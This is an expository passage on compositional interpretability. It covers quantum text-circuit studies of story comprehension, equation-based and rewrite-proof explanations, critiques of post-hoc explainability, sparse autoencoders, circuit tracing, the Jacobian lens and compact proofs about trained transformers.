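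A more practical search starts from the proof someone wants. If the proof stops at a question about Bob just after Alice follows him, the Leader equation is the obvious one to test. This takes a few tests instead of millions, but it only finds equations that people think to look for.

In a large search, some false equations will pass their tests by luck. An equation that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. With 6.5 million candidates that each fail at least that often, about 1,900 tests per candidate would keep the chance of accepting any of them below 5%. This is feasible for a small model because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

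More tests of the same kind don't help when the data themselves are too uniform. Suppose that in every available story, the person being followed is in the kitchen. The Follows equation may then pass every test, but so may

(where ⊗ disc) ∘ follows = kitchen ∘ (disc ⊗ disc)

which means that anyone who follows someone ends up in the kitchen. Ten thousand more stories of the same kind would not show which equation describes the model. One story with Bob in the garden would refute at least one of them. The boxes of a text circuit can be recombined freely, so such a story is easy to build, but someone first has to notice what the data never varied.

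## What tests on trained text-circuit models found

Two studies at Quantinuum looked for equations in trained text circuits. Their models are small enough for a researcher to examine every box. The stories follow known rules, so it is clear which equations a good model should satisfy. Both studies tested the models on longer stories than those in training. A model should handle these if its boxes satisfy rules like Follows.

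### Who is walking the same way?

Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, trained quantum text circuits on artificial stories about people who walk, turn and follow one another. In the simpler version, people face north or south and can turn around, follow someone or go in the opposite direction to someone. In the harder version, they can also face east or west and turn left or right. The question is always whether two people are going in the same direction.

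Each person's wire carries one qubit. All of these wires begin in the same state, because the model replaces every name with "person" and people are distinguished only by their wires. The "follows" box acts on two people's qubits and one spare qubit, which it then discards. Discarding the spare qubit lets the box erase the follower's old direction. The other boxes in the stories are reversible, so they can't erase information.

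The designers built in some equations. They defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then a turn by the follower. In the harder version, "turns right" is the inverse of "turns left", and "turns around" is two left turns. The model had to learn the rest in training, including what "follows" does.

To answer a question, the model compares the story with two statements, one that the two people are going in the same direction and one that they are not. It runs each statement's circuit in reverse on top of the story circuit, with the other people in the story discarded. This gives a probability, called the *overlap*, that measures how well the statement fits the story. The model's answer is the statement with the larger overlap.

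The two-direction model was trained on about 390 stories with at most eight people, who interacted relatively little. The researchers then simulated it exactly on stories with up to 20 people, many with far more interactions, and it answered all of them correctly. This test was not fully independent, because they had used the larger stories to choose which trained model to keep. But they also trained five models on different splits of the small stories and selected them without using the larger ones. Four of the five generalised perfectly. The fifth did worse on larger stories, although it had answered every small one correctly.

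The researchers used Quantinuum's H1-1 quantum computer for stories with 21 to 30 people. It has 20 qubits and the largest circuit would have needed 108, so a program rearranged the circuits to reuse qubits that were no longer needed. They tested 129 of these stories, running each circuit 50 times, and found no significant drop in accuracy. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations because there were only a few stories of each size and only stories that fitted on the machine could be tested. Among those, stories with more people tended to have fewer sentences.

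The four-direction model trained on 874 stories of every type, again with at most eight people. In exact simulations with up to 20 people, its accuracy stayed above 80%.

The comparison with other language models is now mainly of historical interest. Duneau and colleagues trained a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and tested GPT-4 in April 2024. All three scored about 50% on simulated stories with more than eight people, the same as guessing. But the two-direction transformer averaged only about 66% on its own training stories, so it had barely learned the task at any length. It also had to learn 30 names, which made up 62% of its vocabulary, and it had none of the built-in equations. Duneau and colleagues say that no fair direct comparison is possible.

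The transformer scored about 61% on the 129 stories that fitted on H1-1, but about 52% on the full set they came from. The stories in the hardware test may have been easier, although a gap this large could also arise by chance in a sample of that size.

### Reading word boxes off the Bloch sphere

Each person was represented by one qubit, so the researchers could draw the state each wire carries as a point on or inside a ball called the *Bloch sphere*. Points on the surface are pure states, and points inside are mixtures. A measurement can perfectly distinguish two states at opposite points on the surface. A reversible box on one qubit rotates the ball.

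In the two-direction model, "walks north" and "walks south" prepare states close to opposite poles. Training was free to put them elsewhere, so this is a finding about the model. The box for "turns around" is close to a half-turn about a horizontal axis, which swaps the poles. Two equations therefore hold approximately:

around ∘ south ≈ north

around ∘ around ≈ id

The rotation isn't exactly 180°. Thirty turns should leave a person facing their original direction, but in the model they act about the same as one turn. The error must add up to roughly 180° over thirty turns, or about 6° per turn. After fifteen turns, the state is about 90° from the correct pole, and a measurement along the north–south axis gives either direction with equal probability.

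This rarely causes trouble, because "follows" corrects the error. It approximately projects each qubit onto the north–south axis, so a state that has drifted a little moves back towards the nearest pole. If the projection were perfect, a 6° error would put the person at the wrong pole with probability sin²(3°), or about 0.3%. Errors from separate turns therefore do not keep accumulating, as long as people follow each other often enough. The sum of errors used to bound a rewrite proof leaves out these corrections, so it can be too high.

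To examine "follows", the researchers ran it on the four combinations of north and south. They drew each result as a pair of spheres, where each sphere shows how the state of one qubit depends on what someone finds when measuring the other. With the follower on the left, the box should satisfy

follows ∘ (x ⊗ y) = y ⊗ y

for any directions x and y. The trained box comes close, but it leaves the two qubits somewhat entangled. They also compared following someone twice with following them once and judged the results to be approximately equal.

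The four combinations don't fully characterise the box, although Duneau and colleagues say they do. They would if the box were classical and its wires carried only "north" or "south", but two quantum boxes can have the same effect on north and south and still differ on other states. For example, a plain wire and a box that destroys all superpositions both leave north and south unchanged. Imperfect turns produce states other than north and south, and earlier uses of "follows" can entangle people's states, so longer stories may supply inputs that these drawings don't cover.

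The researchers also designed a perfect model by hand. In it, north is 0, south is 1, and turning around swaps them. "Follows" discards the follower's value and copies the other person's. The trained model is similar enough to this one that its success on large stories makes sense.

### How the four-direction model failed

Because of hardware limits, the trained four-direction model had only one qubit per person, while the hand-built model for this version uses two. One qubit is too few because storing one of four directions takes two bits, and nobody can reliably recover two bits from a single qubit. On the trained model's sphere, north is near west and south is near east, so it mostly separates the directions into two pairs.

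One equation that fails describes turning a corner. If Bob turns left and Alice then follows him, the result should be the same as if Alice follows Bob and both then turn left:

follows ∘ (id ⊗ left) = (left ⊗ left) ∘ follows

When both people start facing south, the two sides of the equation give very different quantum states. On the left side, Bob's turn moves his qubit to about halfway between the poles, and "follows" then sends both people to one pole or the other, with equal probability. On the right side, "follows" leaves both near the south pole, and the two turns then take them to the same definite point halfway between the poles.

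The difference doesn't affect every question. We can calculate how the model compares Alice with Bob from the approximate states given by Duneau and colleagues, treating north-west and south-east as the poles. The "same direction" statement has an overlap of about 0.5 with both sides of the equation, while the other statement has an overlap of 0 with the left side and 0.02 with the right. The model therefore gives the correct answer whichever side is used.

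Now suppose that Claire also walks south and turns left. If the model compares her with Alice, the right side of the equation again gives about 0.5 and 0.02, which indicates the correct answer. The left side gives 0.25 for both statements, so the model can do no better than chance. Whether an equation is good enough therefore depends on the question.

The model's mistakes match the grouping on the sphere. It correctly answers questions about people going in the same or opposite directions. When their directions are at right angles, it does well on north with east and south with west, but poorly on north with west and south with east. Right angles were rare in the data because stories with many interactions often end with people facing the same way or opposite ways, so the model could exceed 80% accuracy without learning quarter-turns properly.

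The researchers tested this explanation by adding a sentence to the end of each story, a form of diagram surgery. When one of the two people in the question turned left or right, accuracy fell because many pairs were then at right angles. Turning around made little difference. When one person followed the other or went in the opposite direction, accuracy rose to 100%.

The result for "follows" is what one would expect from an equation like the one for "hanged". If "same way?" stands for the whole step that answers the question, we can write it as

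(same way?) ∘ follows = yes ∘ (disc ⊗ disc)

Perfect accuracy on the tested stories supports this equation but doesn't show that it holds for every pair of states, and Duneau and colleagues don't present the result as a proof.

Someone could have found the same fault without looking inside the model by sorting its answers by the final directions, which the researchers also did. But the sphere also explains the mistakes and suggests a remedy, giving each person a second qubit.

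### Is Andrew in the park?

In the 2025 study, Duneau used a richer vocabulary and compared quantum circuits with neural networks. The stories extend task 6 of bAbI and involve eight people, eight places and four objects. A story might read "Andrew moved to the park. Clara journeyed to the kitchen. Andrew picked up the milk." The model then answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is Andrew in the park?" What people do with objects never affects the answer.

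The question again becomes two statements, "Andrew is in the park" and "Andrew is not in the park", and the model's answer is the one with the larger overlap with the story. In the quantum version, each noun has one qubit and the overlap is a probability. In the neural version, each noun has a list of numbers and each box is a small network. The story and the statement each produce a list of numbers for Andrew and the park, and the model computes the overlap by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Only some of the neural models are linear.

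These models had more to learn about nouns than the direction models did. Andrew and Clara have separate trained states, so a model might learn how Andrew moves to the park without learning how Clara does. Duneau adapted four tests from earlier work on compositional generalisation to look for failures of this kind:

- *Productivity*: does a model trained on shorter stories work on longer ones?
- *Systematicity*: does a model trained on some pairings of people and places work on new pairings?
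- *Substitutivity*: does the model still work when synonyms replace verbs, such as "journeyed" for "went"?
- *Overgeneralisation*: if some training answers are deliberately wrong, does the model follow the general rule or memorise the exceptions?

For the first three, Duneau measured accuracy on a set A like the training data and on a harder set B. The *compositionality factor* is the drop in accuracy from A to B, or zero if there is no drop:

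CFact(A, B) = max(0, acc_A − acc_B)

The *compositionality score* reduces the accuracy on A according to the size of that drop:

CScore(A, B) = (1 − 2·CFact(A, B)) · acc_A

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.95 in training and 0.80 in the test. Its factor is 0.15, and its score is (1 − 0.30) × 0.95 = 0.665. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 on both would score 0.80, although it does no better on the harder stories. A smaller drop raises the score, as does higher accuracy, so readers need both accuracies to interpret it.

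A model that guesses on both the training and test sets scores 0.5, so some results are easy to misread. The models scored only about 0.52 on productivity, but they did much better than guessing. For instance, accuracies of 0.93 in training and 0.71 in the test would give that score.

On productivity and substitutivity, the quantum and neural models scored within 5% of each other. On both tests, training accuracy was about 0.90 to 0.97 and test accuracy about 0.70 to 0.80. The substitutivity scores were around 0.65. Accuracy fell as more verbs were replaced, but longer stories have more verbs to replace, so some of the drop may be due to length.

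The difference between the quantum and neural models was larger for systematicity, at 10% or more. The quantum models scored above 0.6 and the neural models at most 0.5. The non-linear neural model fitted its training stories but scored at chance on new pairings of people and places. This is a serious problem for rewrite explanations, because a rule about anyone who moves to any place must hold for pairs that weren't in the training stories. Drawing the same "moved" box in every sentence doesn't ensure that the box works the same way for every pair.

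In the overgeneralisation test, Duneau reversed a fraction of the training answers and measured how often the models gave the correct answers. With up to 30% of the answers reversed, the quantum model mostly followed the general rule. The neural model showed no clear pattern. Its accuracy dropped on new stories even when all the training answers were correct, so it was probably memorising ordinary stories as well as exceptions.

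The results favour the quantum models on the last two tests, but they don't establish a general advantage. All the networks were small, and the neural results were more sensitive to the choice of settings. Model selection also relied partly on harder stories like those in the test, because performance on easy stories didn't reliably predict performance on hard ones. In cross-validation, quantum models trained on different parts of the data varied considerably.

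### Which equations held

Duneau then looked inside the quantum model trained for productivity to find out why it did worse on longer stories. Boxes that act on more than two qubits are impractical to draw on a Bloch sphere, so the method compares fragments of diagrams instead. Bending a box's input wires round turns it into a state, and the method then measures how much two such states overlap. An overlap of 1 means the states match, and 0 means they are completely distinguishable.

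This direct comparison can be too strict, because two fragments that differ only in a way that never affects the answer are interchangeable for this task. Duneau therefore also used *assertion-relative* overlaps, where an assertion is one of the two candidate answers. To compare two fragments, Duneau attached the same assertion to the top of each, discarded any other wires, and measured the overlap between the results, once with "Andrew is in the park" and once with "Andrew is not in the park".

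The comparison measures how similarly two story fragments behave with the assertion attached, whereas answering a question measures how well the assertion fits a story. Two fragments can have a low overlap and still lead to the same answer.

The model learned similar states for all the people and similar states for all the places. The movement verbs should all have been synonyms, but they formed two almost completely distinguishable groups. The larger group did almost nothing to the person's wire. The model may still represent movement, because the box for "to" surrounds the verb and also acts on the place. The object verbs looked different from one another when compared directly, but relative to the assertions, the verbs for picking something up behaved alike and the verbs for putting something down varied more.

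The model did well on the simplest stories. "Andrew moves to the park" matched the positive assertion almost perfectly. A story in which nothing had happened to Andrew or the park matched the negative assertion almost perfectly, although no training story introduced a person this way. The model also correctly treated Andrew as absent from the park when he had only picked something up.

Longer fragments gave mixed results. The table shows some of the pairs that Duneau compared, with both assertions about Andrew and the park:

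| First fragment | Second fragment | Should they match? | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew enters the park | Nothing happens | No | Very small |
| Andrew enters the park | Andrew enters the kitchen | No | Close to 0 |
| Andrew enters the park | Clara enters the park | No | Close to 0 for "is not in", large for "is in" |
| Andrew enters the park, then the kitchen | Andrew enters the kitchen, then the park | No | Fairly high |
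| Andrew enters the kitchen, then the park | Andrew enters the park | Yes | About 0.5 |
| Clara enters the park, then Andrew does | Andrew enters the park, then Clara does | Yes | Low |
| Andrew enters the park, then Clara does | Andrew enters the park | Yes | About 0.5 |
| Andrew grabs something, then enters the park | Andrew enters the park | Yes | High |
| Andrew puts something down, then enters the park | Andrew enters the park | Yes | Lower |

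The model has learned that moving matters and that the park and the kitchen are different places, and it largely ignores "grab". But it doesn't reliably discard Andrew's earlier locations, and other people entering the park affects its output.

This is partly because most of the boxes are reversible, as Duneau made little use of spare qubits that a box could discard. A reversible box cannot erase the information that Andrew was in the kitchen. It can only move it elsewhere, and some of it may still affect the answer, so Duneau finds the failure unsurprising. In the direction model, "follows" has a qubit to discard, which avoided a similar problem.

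### Why longer stories were harder

From these comparisons, Duneau concluded that the model answers something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" The slides for Duneau's talk, *Compositionality in NLP*, make the same point by replacing "Andrew" with "somebody". This confusion would cause few mistakes in a very short story, where often only one person has been to the park, but it causes more as other people begin to move around.

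To check this explanation, Duneau sorted the stories by the number of *confounding* sentences, which mention the place in the question, whether or not they are about the person in the question. A story whose answer is "yes" always has at least one, because the count includes the sentence that puts Andrew in the park. Plotting accuracy against this number roughly separated the stories the model got right from those it got wrong. When someone else was in the place, the model tended to give the wrong answer, usually "yes".

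A model can do well on short stories for a reason that fails on long ones. Suppose that in every sentence about someone else, that person goes to one of the eight places at random. With three such sentences, the chance that at least one mentions the park is 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%. With twelve, it is about 80%. The real stories also contain sentences about objects, and people may leave the park again, but the number of confounding sentences still tends to grow with length.

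The rule "somebody is in the park" doesn't account for all the measurements, though. If the model followed it exactly, the order in which Andrew and Clara arrived wouldn't matter, and adding Clara after Andrew would change nothing. But the overlap for order of arrival was low, and the overlap for adding Clara was only about 0.5. These differences may not change the final answer, because it depends only on which of two overlaps is larger. Still, they mean that the rule is a useful summary of many mistakes but is not proved by the measured equations.

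The model also has some information about who moved. Replacing Andrew with Clara made a large difference relative to the negative assertion and a small one relative to the positive assertion. Duneau notes that changing one assertion's overlap could be enough to change the answer, but did not check whether the differences were in the right direction. Running both fragments against both assertions and comparing the margins would help determine whether they were.

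### Could the equations prove an answer?

In both studies, the researchers checked equations one at a time and used the results, along with accuracy figures, to describe how the model worked. This explained successes and exposed faults, but it was not a complete rewrite explanation because the researchers never chained equations together to derive an output.

For the two-direction model, a short proof seems within reach. Take the story "Alice walks north. Bob walks south. Bob turns around." To show that Alice and Bob are going the same way, one could argue:

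1. The diagram is (same way?) ∘ (north ⊗ (around ∘ south)).
2. Since around ∘ south ≈ north, it is approximately (same way?) ∘ (north ⊗ north).
3. The model answers "yes" when both people face north.

Duneau and colleagues present evidence for everything this proof uses. If someone follows another person, the equation for "follows" gives the next pair of directions, so one could extend the proof to a longer story sentence by sentence. This would amount to working out everyone's direction by hand, which is easy to understand but uses only equations about definite directions.

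The proof doesn't include a bound on its error, but one can be calculated for the turning box from the 6° estimate. Replacing a rotation with one that differs by 6° changes the probability of a measurement result by at most sin(3°), or about 0.05. Adding these errors gives a bound above 0.5 after ten turns, although the trained model continues to favour the correct pole for almost fifteen. For "follows", the study includes pictures of the output but no bound that covers every input, including entangled ones. Without such a bound, we can't tell how reliable the conclusion of a proof is for a story with 30 people.

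The equations for the park model are much further from supporting a proof. Suppose Andrew enters the kitchen and then the park. Dropping the kitchen from the story requires the equation whose measured overlap was about 0.5. For pure quantum states, an overlap of F allows the probability of a measurement result to differ by as much as √(1 − F). An overlap of 0.5 allows a difference of about 0.71, which is too large to be useful. Even a high overlap is not enough by itself, since an overlap of 0.99 allows a difference of 0.10, and five such steps could add up to an error of 0.5. Some of the results in this study are mixed states, for which the distance would have to be measured in another way.

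One of the measurements suggests how a rewrite proof of a wrong answer might begin. Relative to "Andrew is in the park", Clara entering the park has a large overlap with Andrew entering it. For a story where only Clara enters, the proof might therefore replace her move with Andrew's and show that the positive assertion still fits well. It would also have to show that the negative assertion fits less well, since the model says "yes" only in that case. Relative to the negative assertion, the two moves are almost completely distinguishable, so the proof would have to establish that assertion's overlap separately.

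To address these faults, Duneau proposes adding more spare qubits to the boxes, or giving each noun an extra qubit that the circuit eventually discards. Either change would give the model somewhere to put Andrew's old location before discarding it. The model would still have to learn to use the extra qubits, and measuring the same overlaps again would show whether it had.

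## Explaining ordinary networks after training instead

Duneau could test what a model had learned about "Andrew enters the park" because every word had its own box before training began. Everyday language models have no such boxes, so anyone explaining them has to look for meaningful parts after training. Tull and colleagues doubt that this can work, citing two earlier critiques. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that an explanation that differs from the model must sometimes be wrong. Freiesleben and König's *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that networks have little reason to learn human concepts.

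### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin illustrates the danger with an explanation model that agrees with the original model on 90% of inputs. One person in ten then receives a wrong explanation, and no recipient can tell whether theirs is wrong.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) turns Rudin's claim into a theorem. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the model's function f. Every explanation shorter than K(f) has some error, and the shortest one without error has length K(f). But K(f) can be far smaller than the trained model. A network with a million weights might just add two numbers, and "it adds them" would be an exact explanation. One function can also have many descriptions, some much easier to read than others. Rudin could fairly reply that people should then use the shorter program instead of the network, but someone would first have to find it by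 studying the network.

Tull and colleagues cite both papers against post-hoc methods, but Freiesleben and König disagree with Rudin about whether these methods can be wrong. They list "XAI Methods can be Wrong" among the field's misconceptions. They think each method correctly describes one aspect of a model, and that people make the mistake of reading more into it. Other researchers have shown that someone can alter a model so that LIME gives almost any explanation they like. Freiesleben and König reply that nobody can fool every method all the time, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

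Another reply compares explanations with scientific models, which also leave things out. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplification can give real understanding if its users know where and how it departs from the truth. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that post-hoc methods can support "objectual" understanding, a grasp of how things in a domain connect, which someone can have to some degree without an actual explanation. That may be enough for a scientist, but a defendant who wants the reason for one decision needs more.

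How much an approximation helps such a person depends on what is known about its error. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose score is above 0.5. A surrogate that reproduces 90% of the decisions could be wrong about any particular applicant. If the surrogate's score is known to be within 0.05 of the model's for *every* applicant, then the model must approve anyone the surrogate scores at 0.6, but it could approve or reject someone the surrogate scores at 0.52. An approximate rewrite proof provides this kind of bound, which is just as hard to establish for a neural network.

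Rudin also objects that a second model can match the first one's outputs, even perfectly, while using different information. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, and in her data both are correlated with race. A second model that used race could therefore match the first quite well and produce the explanation that someone "will be arrested because they are black", although the first model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

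Avoiding such mistakes requires looking at the steps inside the model as well as its outputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to do this by identifying the parts of a trained network and working out what they do. This can succeed only if the parts do something people can describe.

### Sparse features and human concepts

Freiesleben and König give several reasons for doubt. Some training methods, such as dropout, penalise a network for relying on single neurons, which pushes it to spread information out. A neuron may become active when a bird's wings are visible, yet removing it may barely affect how the network classifies birds. People also share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and training a bird classifier involves no communication. This point is weaker for language models, which learn from text that people wrote for one another.

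Researchers now mostly look for concepts in *directions*, which are patterns across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each of the network's internal states as a sum of a few of them. Someone then labels each direction, or *feature*, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. The researchers then turned to real network activations and compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed the directions or the activation patterns at random:

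| Test | Trained SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Since the random versions do almost as well, a readable label is poor evidence that the network uses the concept. The concepts may still be present, but the usual scores can't show whether an SAE has found them.

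A feature can also match a true one yet have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of matched features were causally inert in a poor SAE and 9% in an excellent one. Some inert features pointed in almost exactly the right direction. Most of these tests used models small enough to rerun on an ordinary processor in about three minutes, though a small initial check of a published SAE showed a similar pattern. The wing neuron therefore illustrates a real problem, but one that affected few matches in the excellent SAE.

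### How much an attribution graph covers

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), addresses this by building a *replacement model*, which keeps much of a language model but replaces its multilayer perceptrons, the networks that process each token between attention steps, with a *cross-layer transcoder*. The transcoder imitates their outputs using a small number of active features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph* of how the features influence one another and the predicted word.

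The method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, so the effects along different paths add up. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the words it did. The graph also contains *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and these have no labels.

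Two scores measure how much of the graph avoids the error nodes. *Completeness* is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors. *Replacement* is the fraction of influence from the input words to the answer that never passes through an error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts and reports that the best one scores 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement with transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models.

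We would expect this gap between the scores if errors build up from step to step. If a tenth of the influence came from errors at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the total would arrive by a fully labelled path, even though each step would be 90% complete.

Neither score measures whether the replacement model behaves like the original. To test that, researchers remove the error nodes, run the replacement model by itself and compare its predictions with the original's. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the Anthropic paper, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the tasks it was studying. At that size it also found no circuit for extracting information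 to remember, one of the abilities it studied, so a replacement model can match the original closely without providing the explanation researchers want.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that this behavioural test matters most, because a replacement model should explain the behaviour unaided and respond to changes as the original does. Its transcoders did worse on this test than a simpler method that keeps a limited number of the network's own neurons. With the transcoders, the predicted probabilities moved further from the original's.

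### Concepts a model can put into words

The best evidence that networks use human concepts comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They start from words instead of unlabelled features. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's internal state at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is its final state at the same or a later token. The average runs over token positions in a thousand prompts. J_ℓ therefore estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the model's likely output at that token or later ones. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output matrix gives one direction for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

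When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amount of "spider" in the internal state with the amount of "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

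The researchers also tested whether the word directions affect the model's answers or merely correlate with them. They estimated a direction for each unspoken concept from prompts that implied it, without using the lens. They then split this direction into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the word part at its original value, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the word directions.

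This answers part of Freiesleben and König's objection, because "spider" plays the same causal role in the model that it would play in a person's reasoning. But the method finds only concepts that people have a word for, usually a single-token word, so it could not reveal a concept that people lack.

It also leaves most of the internal state unread, since the word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. This figure doesn't measure their effect on behaviour, which the researchers tested separately. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one after a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active word directions across many layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but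 hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment.

Freiesleben and König objected to the hope that every part of a network stands for something people recognise. The 2026 results give that hope little support, although some important parts evidently do stand for something recognisable. Having some named parts is not enough to make a model compositionally interpretable.

### Equations and proofs without named parts

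Researchers can still prove things about a network whose parts have no names. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did this by multiplying out the algebra of small transformers. Take one with a single layer of attention, and ignore position information and normalisation. Let x be the input tokens, E the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and U the matrix that turns vectors into scores for the next token. Attention head h moves information between positions according to a table A_h and transforms it by a matrix V_h. Then

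U(Ex + Σ_h V_h E x A_hᵀ) = UEx + Σ_h (U V_h E) x A_hᵀ

The two sides are exactly equal, but the right side is easier to read. Each entry of U V_h E is how much attending to one token raises the score of another. Both tokens have a meaning, so this box has an interpretation even though V_h has none.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. Two layers of twelve heads give 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, compared with 13 for one layer. The method also can't multiply out a multilayer perceptron, because the perceptron isn't linear.

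In *On the Anatomy of Attention*, Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to string diagrams of attention, rewriting one architecture into another. Their equations relate architectures, so they don't show what a particular model learned.

Proofs of performance concern particular trained models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, one proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the mechanism. The model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, so the proof can bound how much any smaller number interferes. This requires checking only 64² = 4,096 pairs, but the proof has to assume that all the worst interference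 happens together, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave better bounds. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors in the weights, which add up over the steps of the proof. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to networks that learn group operations, such as combining permutations.

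These proofs are as rigorous as a rewrite explanation, and unlike the Alice example, they concern trained networks. But by Tull and colleagues' standard, they lack interpreted intermediate steps. A bound on a product of weight matrices or a list of 16.8 million runs can be correct without meaning anything to the reader. The proofs also lack equations like Follows, which someone can reuse for the next question. A guarantee that a model is right on 95% of inputs doesn't explain why it gave any particular answer.

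### Making the labels agree with the behaviour

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), tries to connect the two traditions. It keeps Tull and colleagues' definition of a compositional model but lets researchers search for the diagram after training.

Its first requirement concerns labels. One interpretation, I_S, assigns an explanation to each box because of its place in the diagram. Another, I_C, looks only at the process that implements the box and describes what it does. The two must agree:

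I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦−⟧

Suppose I_S labels a box "moves the follower to the leader's location", but the trained box leaves both people where they are. I_C will then describe the box as doing nothing, and the equation fails. The equation therefore excludes the untrained text circuit that met both Tull and colleagues' definition and Duneau's. It also requires two boxes with the same implementation to have the same explanation, whatever words they come from. However, the test still depends on someone supplying an I_C that reliably describes what a box does.

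Agreement alone doesn't make an explanation useful, because "a mathematical function" correctly describes every box in a neural network. Gauderis and colleagues therefore measure quality by *description length*, the number of bits needed to communicate the model's behaviour:

L(⟦D⟧) = L(I_S(D)) + L(⟦D⟧ | I_S(D))

The first term is the *complexity* of the explanation. The second measures *faithfulness* by the number of bits needed to correct the explanation so that it matches the model. For example, listing a model's yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions takes 1,000 bits. If a 40-bit rule correctly predicts all but three of them, and identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, the total is about 70 bits.

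Gauderis and colleagues don't simply minimise this total, since that could trade accuracy for brevity. They set a tolerance ε and look for the least complex explanation that stays within it. Someone who has only the explanation must be able to rebuild each box f, using a reconstruction map I_C\*, so that

d(⟦f⟧, I_C\*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

where d is a chosen distance. "A mathematical function" now fails, because nobody could rebuild the box from it. The choice of d matters as much as ε. If it covers only typical data, the explanation may break down when someone intervenes on the model, so a causal claim needs a d that covers interventions too. And a tolerance for each box is not a tolerance for the whole diagram, because errors accumulate as they do in a rewrite proof.

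### Restructuring a trained model's diagram

Measuring complexity is harder, since it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that complexity is at most the sum of two other quantities. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of every box. *Interpretation complexity* is how hard it is to relate those contents to human concepts. A computer can calculate representation complexity once someone has chosen an encoding.

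*Compressive refinement* reduces representation complexity by replacing the model's diagram with a simpler one that computes the same function, either exactly or within ε. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier that takes 64 features and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire.

1. Drawn as one box, the classifier has 4 × 64 parameters and costs 2,096 bits.
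2. In the second diagram, 32 of the features enter a box f with four outputs. Both the animal box and the colour box read these outputs, and the colour box also reads the other 32 features directly. This costs 1,824 bits.
3. The refined diagram removes the connection from f to the colour box, which saves eight parameters and a wire. It costs 1,744 bits.

The last step leaves the function unchanged only if those eight parameters were zero, or close enough to zero for the chosen ε. If so, the refined diagram shows that the first 32 features have no path to the colour, which the earlier diagram did not show. A no-influence argument therefore now applies to the model, even though nobody designed it to support one.

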